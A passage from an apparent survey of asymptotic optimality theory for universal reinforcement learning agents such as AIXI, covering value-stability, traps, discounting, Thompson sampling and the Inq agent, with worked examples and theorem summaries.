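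If the agent in the row of slot-machine arms can go back only one arm at a time, instead of straight to arm 0, the environment is still recoverable but not always value-stable. Suppose that arm 0 always pays 1 and the other arms never pay. An agent that has taken k steps up needs k steps to get back, so its recovery loss is k.

Even so, a single policy is self-optimizing for all rows of this kind. In stage m, the agent pulls each of the arms 0 to m another m times, then goes to the arm with the best record so far and pulls it m^4 times. In stage 10, testing and travel take at most about 140 steps, compared with 10,000 pulls of the chosen arm. The share of testing and travel shrinks to zero, and the agent eventually tries every arm, so its average reward approaches V*. The agent postpones long walks until they take up only a small share of its time, so it never has to recover from a long walk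 in the wrong direction.

### What an agent can guarantee when there are traps

For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter defined a worst-case value, W*. It is the greatest lower bound, over all possible histories, of the best long-run average reward that an agent can still attain with certainty. For example, an agent's first action might take it into one of two rooms that it can never leave, each with several levers. If the best lever gives a reward of 1 per step in one room and 0.6 in the other, V* is 1 and W* is 0.6.

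An environment is worst-case value-stable if an informed agent can catch up with reference rewards that average W*, instead of V*, as quickly as value-stability requires. For any countable class of such environments, one policy earns a long-run average of at least W* in each. In the example, an agent in the poorer room would still have to find the best lever. The policy works like the one for value-stable environments, except that after every step it recomputes the best value each environment still allows. If only the upper limit of the average has to reach the corresponding worst-case value, the agent does not have to recover quickly.

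The guarantee is empty in both trap environments, because W* is 0 and every policy meets the standard. A single action that permanently ends all reward is enough to make the guarantee empty, even if an agent could easily avoid it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the agent a mentor it can ask for help, which Ryabko and Hutter's agent does not have, so that it does not have to discover every trap by trying it.

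## 2010 to 2026: what universal agents such as AIXI can and cannot learn

Ryabko and Hutter's policy learns any countable class of value-stable environments, and Hutter proved in 2002 that Bayes-optimal policies succeed wherever some other policy does. Together, these results imply that a Bayesian agent also learns every such class only under an extra condition, because the two theorems define success differently. The theorems give no guarantee for AIXI, whose class contains every computable environment. Later researchers therefore turned to weaker standards of success and to agents that explore more than AIXI does.

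### Combining the theorems of 2002 and 2006

Ryabko and Hutter compare an agent's limiting average reward with V*, the highest that any single policy can attain. Hutter's theorem uses the best expected average reward over exactly m steps, which a different policy may attain for each m. As m grows, this best m-step average can stay above V*, but it cannot stay below V*, because the policy that attains V* is one of the candidates.

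If the best m-step average tends to V* in every environment of the class, the two theorems can be combined. Because rewards are bounded, the expected average reward of Ryabko and Hutter's policy also tends to V*, so the gap between it and the best m-step average tends to zero. By the 2002 theorem, the Bayes-optimal policies for longer and longer horizons m then do equally well. The condition holds, for example, in the rows of slot-machine arms, where no policy can expect more than V* at any step.

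It fails in the following example, which comes from neither paper. Two environments differ only in which of two buttons is the right one. At each step, the agent can press a button or wait, and waiting earns no reward. If the agent's first press is at step k and on the right button, it gets a reward of 1 per step for k steps and nothing afterwards. If its first press is on the wrong button, it never gets any reward.

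In both environments, an agent that presses at step k earns at most k in total, so every policy has a limiting average reward of 0. V* is therefore 0, and every policy is self-optimizing in Ryabko and Hutter's sense. Both environments are also trivially value-stable, because the reference rewards can all be 0 and no agent can earn less than that.

However, an informed agent that knows it has 1,000 steps can press the correct button at step 500 and average about 1/2. An uninformed agent learns nothing by waiting, so it has to guess. If it guesses at random, it averages at most about 1/4 in each environment, and any bias that raises its average in one lowers it in the other. No sequence of policies approaches 1/2 in both environments, so none is self-optimizing in the 2002 sense.

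### Average and discounted reward

Most later work on universal agents uses discounted rewards. The reward at step i has a weight γ_i, and the weights have a finite sum. The value at step k is the weighted average of the rewards from step k onwards. Ryabko and Hutter wrote that their results also apply to discounted value under quite general conditions, which depend on the effective horizon, the number of steps it takes to cover half of the remaining weight.

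Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) assumes that the discount weights never increase. Under geometric discounting, where γ_i = γ^i for some γ below 1, the horizon is constant, at 14 steps for γ = 0.95. If the discounted value converges, the average reward converges to the same limit, but the average can converge when the discounted value does not. For example, if the rewards are one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average tends to 1/2. The blocks eventually become much longer than the horizon, so the discounted value keeps moving between almost 0 and almost 1.

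Under quadratic discounting, where γ_i = 1/(i(i+1)), the agent's horizon at step k is k steps, and the average reward converges if and only if the discounted value does. Weights that fall even more slowly, such as 1/(i·(ln i)²), give a horizon that grows like k². Convergence of the average then implies convergence of the discounted value, but not the other way around. For example, when rewards come in blocks of doubling length, the discounted value tends to 1/2 while the average keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3. Whenever both limits exist, they are equal.

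Ryabko and Hutter's guarantee therefore carries over to quadratic discounting, but not automatically to geometric discounting. Their agent may keep testing rival hypotheses forever, in longer and longer trials. The fraction of its time spent on these trials approaches zero, but a single trial can take up an entire 14-step horizon.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

No policy is self-optimizing for AIXI's class, partly because of traps. Removing the traps would not change this, because the class also contains ν_0 and every ν_s, and no single policy can learn all of them.

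A more lenient standard compares the agent's expected discounted value at each step only with the best value attainable from its own history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero on average over time. The weak version allows serious mistakes as long as the share of steps they take up approaches zero.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) proved that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any static prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), this refuted the conjecture, and the proof's key idea was that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

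A simple class of environments shows how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring too soon. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever gives 0 until some step s and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns positive prior probability to every possible s and to "never", and discounts geometrically with γ = 0.95. If it pulls the second lever and gets 0, it loses 0.5 relative to the first lever. If it gets 1, it gains 0.5 at that step and at every later one, a discounted total about 20 times the loss from a failed test. Testing the second lever is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of getting 1 is at least about 5%.

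A failed test of the second lever at step t rules out every s up to t. The total prior weight of all later values of s shrinks toward zero as t grows, while the weight of "never" stays the same. After finitely many failed tests, the probability that the second lever gives a reward now or later is below the threshold, and the agent never tries it again. It then gets no further evidence, because pulling the first lever gives no information about the second. If the second lever starts to give rewards after the last test, the agent gets 0.5 per step forever when it could get 1.

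These environments have no traps, and an informed agent can switch levers at any time. They are all value-stable, so Ryabko and Hutter's policy attains the best average reward in each. For this class, the theorems of 2002 and 2006 together also imply that Bayes-optimal policies for horizon m approach the best average as m grows. The discounted agent fails because it assigns only a limited value to a discovery, even one that would increase its reward forever.

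### What no agent can do

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could do what AIXI cannot. They proved three impossibility results for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for this class under any computable discounting. The proof starts with an environment where the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking "down" many times in a row, since each such run would noticeably lower its value. For γ = 0.95, a run of six is long enough. A second environment is the same until some late step, after which six "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for "down". The agent no longer takes six in a row, so it never discovers this reward and continues to get at most 1/2, although always taking "down" would be worth about 0.77.

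No computable policy is even weakly optimal, for the same reason that no computable policy can learn to predict every computable sequence.

Under quadratic discounting, no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. The proof first uses an environment where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. If the agent takes "down" from step t all the way to step 2t, its value, averaged over all steps so far, is at least 1/64 below the best possible. A weakly optimal agent can therefore do this only finitely many times. In a second environment, a reward of 1 becomes available only after a run of this length that comes later than the agent's last one. The agent never makes that run, so its value stays at least 1/8 below the best attainable.

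This counterexample is much like Ryabko and Hutter's ν_0 and ν_s, although Lattimore and Hutter do not make the comparison. In both cases, the agent can discover the higher reward only by exploring for about as long as it has already been running, and in one of the possible environments that exploration is wasted. The similarity is unsurprising because average and discounted rewards have the same limits under quadratic discounting.

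### Exploring in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found a policy that is weakly optimal with probability 1. The agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history. At each step n, it also has a probability of 1/n of starting a burst of exploration, in which it acts at random for log n steps. With natural logarithms, this comes to about 14 bursts in the first million steps, totaling about 95 steps.

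The agent moves down the list only when its history contradicts the current hypothesis, and it never moves past the true environment, so it eventually settles on some hypothesis ν. Suppose that acting optimally for ν kept falling short by more than a small amount. Then infinitely often there would be a sequence of h actions that would produce a history contradicting ν, where h depends only on the discounting and the size of the shortfall. Each random burst has a small but fixed chance of containing the right sequence, so with probability 1 one of the bursts would eventually contain it and the agent would abandon ν.

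Bursts have to become longer because isolated random steps would miss rewards that require a long run of actions. For γ = 0.95 and an average shortfall of 0.1, the proof relies on bursts of at least 72 steps, which do not occur until about step 10^31. The policy is uncomputable, partly because no program can find the first consistent environment on the list.

The existence of this policy is consistent with Orseau's result. By the discounted version of Hutter's 2002 theorem, a Bayes-optimal policy succeeds if some other policy succeeds after every history, including those that the other policy would never have produced itself. Lattimore and Hutter's policy does not meet this condition, because it has to choose its own actions. In the example with two levers, suppose it takes over from an agent that has only ever pulled the first lever, and that "never" comes first on its list. It will mostly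 go on pulling the first lever, and until it learns from a burst that the second is worth pulling, it falls short just as the Bayesian agent does.

Like Ryabko and Hutter's agent, Lattimore and Hutter's acts on a working hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it, but it explores at random instead of by acting optimally for a rival environment. Lattimore and Hutter believed they could extend their result to random environments "along the lines of" Ryabko and Hutter's work, but expected the analysis to be "messy and complex". Lattimore later showed that BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration phases, is weakly optimal in such environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps.

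An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal under asymptotic optimality, as it does under Hutter's discounted standard of 2002. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out this weakness themselves. In the two trap environments, every policy is therefore strongly optimal after the first step. The loss still counts under Ryabko and Hutter's standard, because V* is what an informed agent could have earned from the start.

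### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a way of exploring that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for bandit problems. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a version for any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones. Their agent draws an environment, follows the optimal policy for it for one effective horizon, a period long enough to cover almost all of the remaining discount weight, and then draws again.

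Thompson sampling solves the problem with the second lever. A 1% chance that the lever already gives a reward is too small for the Bayes-optimal agent to test it, but Thompson sampling still draws such an environment about once in a hundred times, so it never permanently stops testing the lever.

Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best value attainable from its history goes to zero, which means that the probability of a gap larger than any fixed size also goes to zero. The agent is not strongly optimal, because it can draw a wrong environment infinitely often, and each time it follows the wrong plan for a whole horizon. They left open whether the agent is weakly optimal.

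Exploration of this kind can sacrifice a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues give the example of a bandit problem with n + 1 arms, in which the first arm gives a reward of 1 − ε, one unknown arm gives 1, and the others give nothing. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.95 always pulls the first arm and, over 1,000 steps, loses 10 in reward compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about half of the arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500.

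The paper also has a result on regret, the difference between the expected total reward of the best policy for the first m steps and that of the agent. Regret is sublinear if it becomes negligible relative to m. An agent in a trap can lose reward at every step, so sublinear regret requires a condition on the environment, which Leike and colleagues call recoverability. As t grows, the best expected discounted value after t steps must become almost the same whatever the agent did during those steps. In effect, recovery must take up a vanishing share of the agent's horizon, whereas Ryabko and Hutter's condition of the same name allows recovery to take any length of time.

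Under geometric discounting the horizon never grows, so recovery would have to become faster and faster to pass this test. Even POMDPs with finitely many states, where every state can be reached from every other, can fail it. They pass if the horizon grows without bound. For example, with weights γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, half of the remaining weight lies within about 139 steps at step 10,000 and within about 1,390 at step one million. A recovery that always takes 50 steps therefore matters less and less.

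If the environment is recoverable in this sense, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps. Sublinear regret means that the agent's expected average approaches the best m-step average, which is the standard in Hutter's 2002 theorem. For a countable class of such environments, the Bayes-optimal policies for growing horizons m therefore also meet that standard. The two button environments are not recoverable, because an agent that has pressed the wrong button can no longer expect the reward it could have expected after waiting.

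### A strongly optimal agent

The 2011 proof that strong optimality is impossible covers only deterministic policies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, found a policy that chooses some of its actions at random and is strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones. The result requires a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting.

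Randomness helps because an agent's value is an average over what it might do next. A deterministic agent that is about to explore is certain to lose reward, so its value drops each time. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t has only about a 1.4% chance of exploring during the 14 steps after step 1,000. The effect of exploration on its value goes to zero over time, but with probability 1 it still explores infinitely often.

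However, the agent must not commit itself to long explorations. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps starting bursts of exploration, and its value falls for the length of each burst. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, decides again at every step whether to explore. It considers plans of every length m that would teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. It takes the next action of such a plan with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain from the plan, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m+1)).

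The total information Inq can expect to gain is finite, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. Eventually, even the most informative plans of any given length would give it little new information, so it can predict the results of other plans of that length too. But its probability of choosing a ten-step plan is at most 1/1,100 at each step, so the chance of choosing the same plan ten times in a row is less than 1 in 10^30. As with the earlier agents, there is no guarantee of how long learning will take.

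Inq is uncomputable, but Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation in grid worlds with a single source of reward, averaging over 50 simulations. On a 10×10 grid it performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20×20 grid it matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling, which tended to act at random when it sampled an environment whose reward was beyond its planning horizon. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they have not proved it.

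Inq does not avoid traps either. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and never gets another reward would also be strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues argue that an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it tries every trap. In a class as large as AIXI's, an action that ends all reward in one environment may lead to the highest reward in another that fits the same history, so an agent that always avoided the action would fall short in the second environment.
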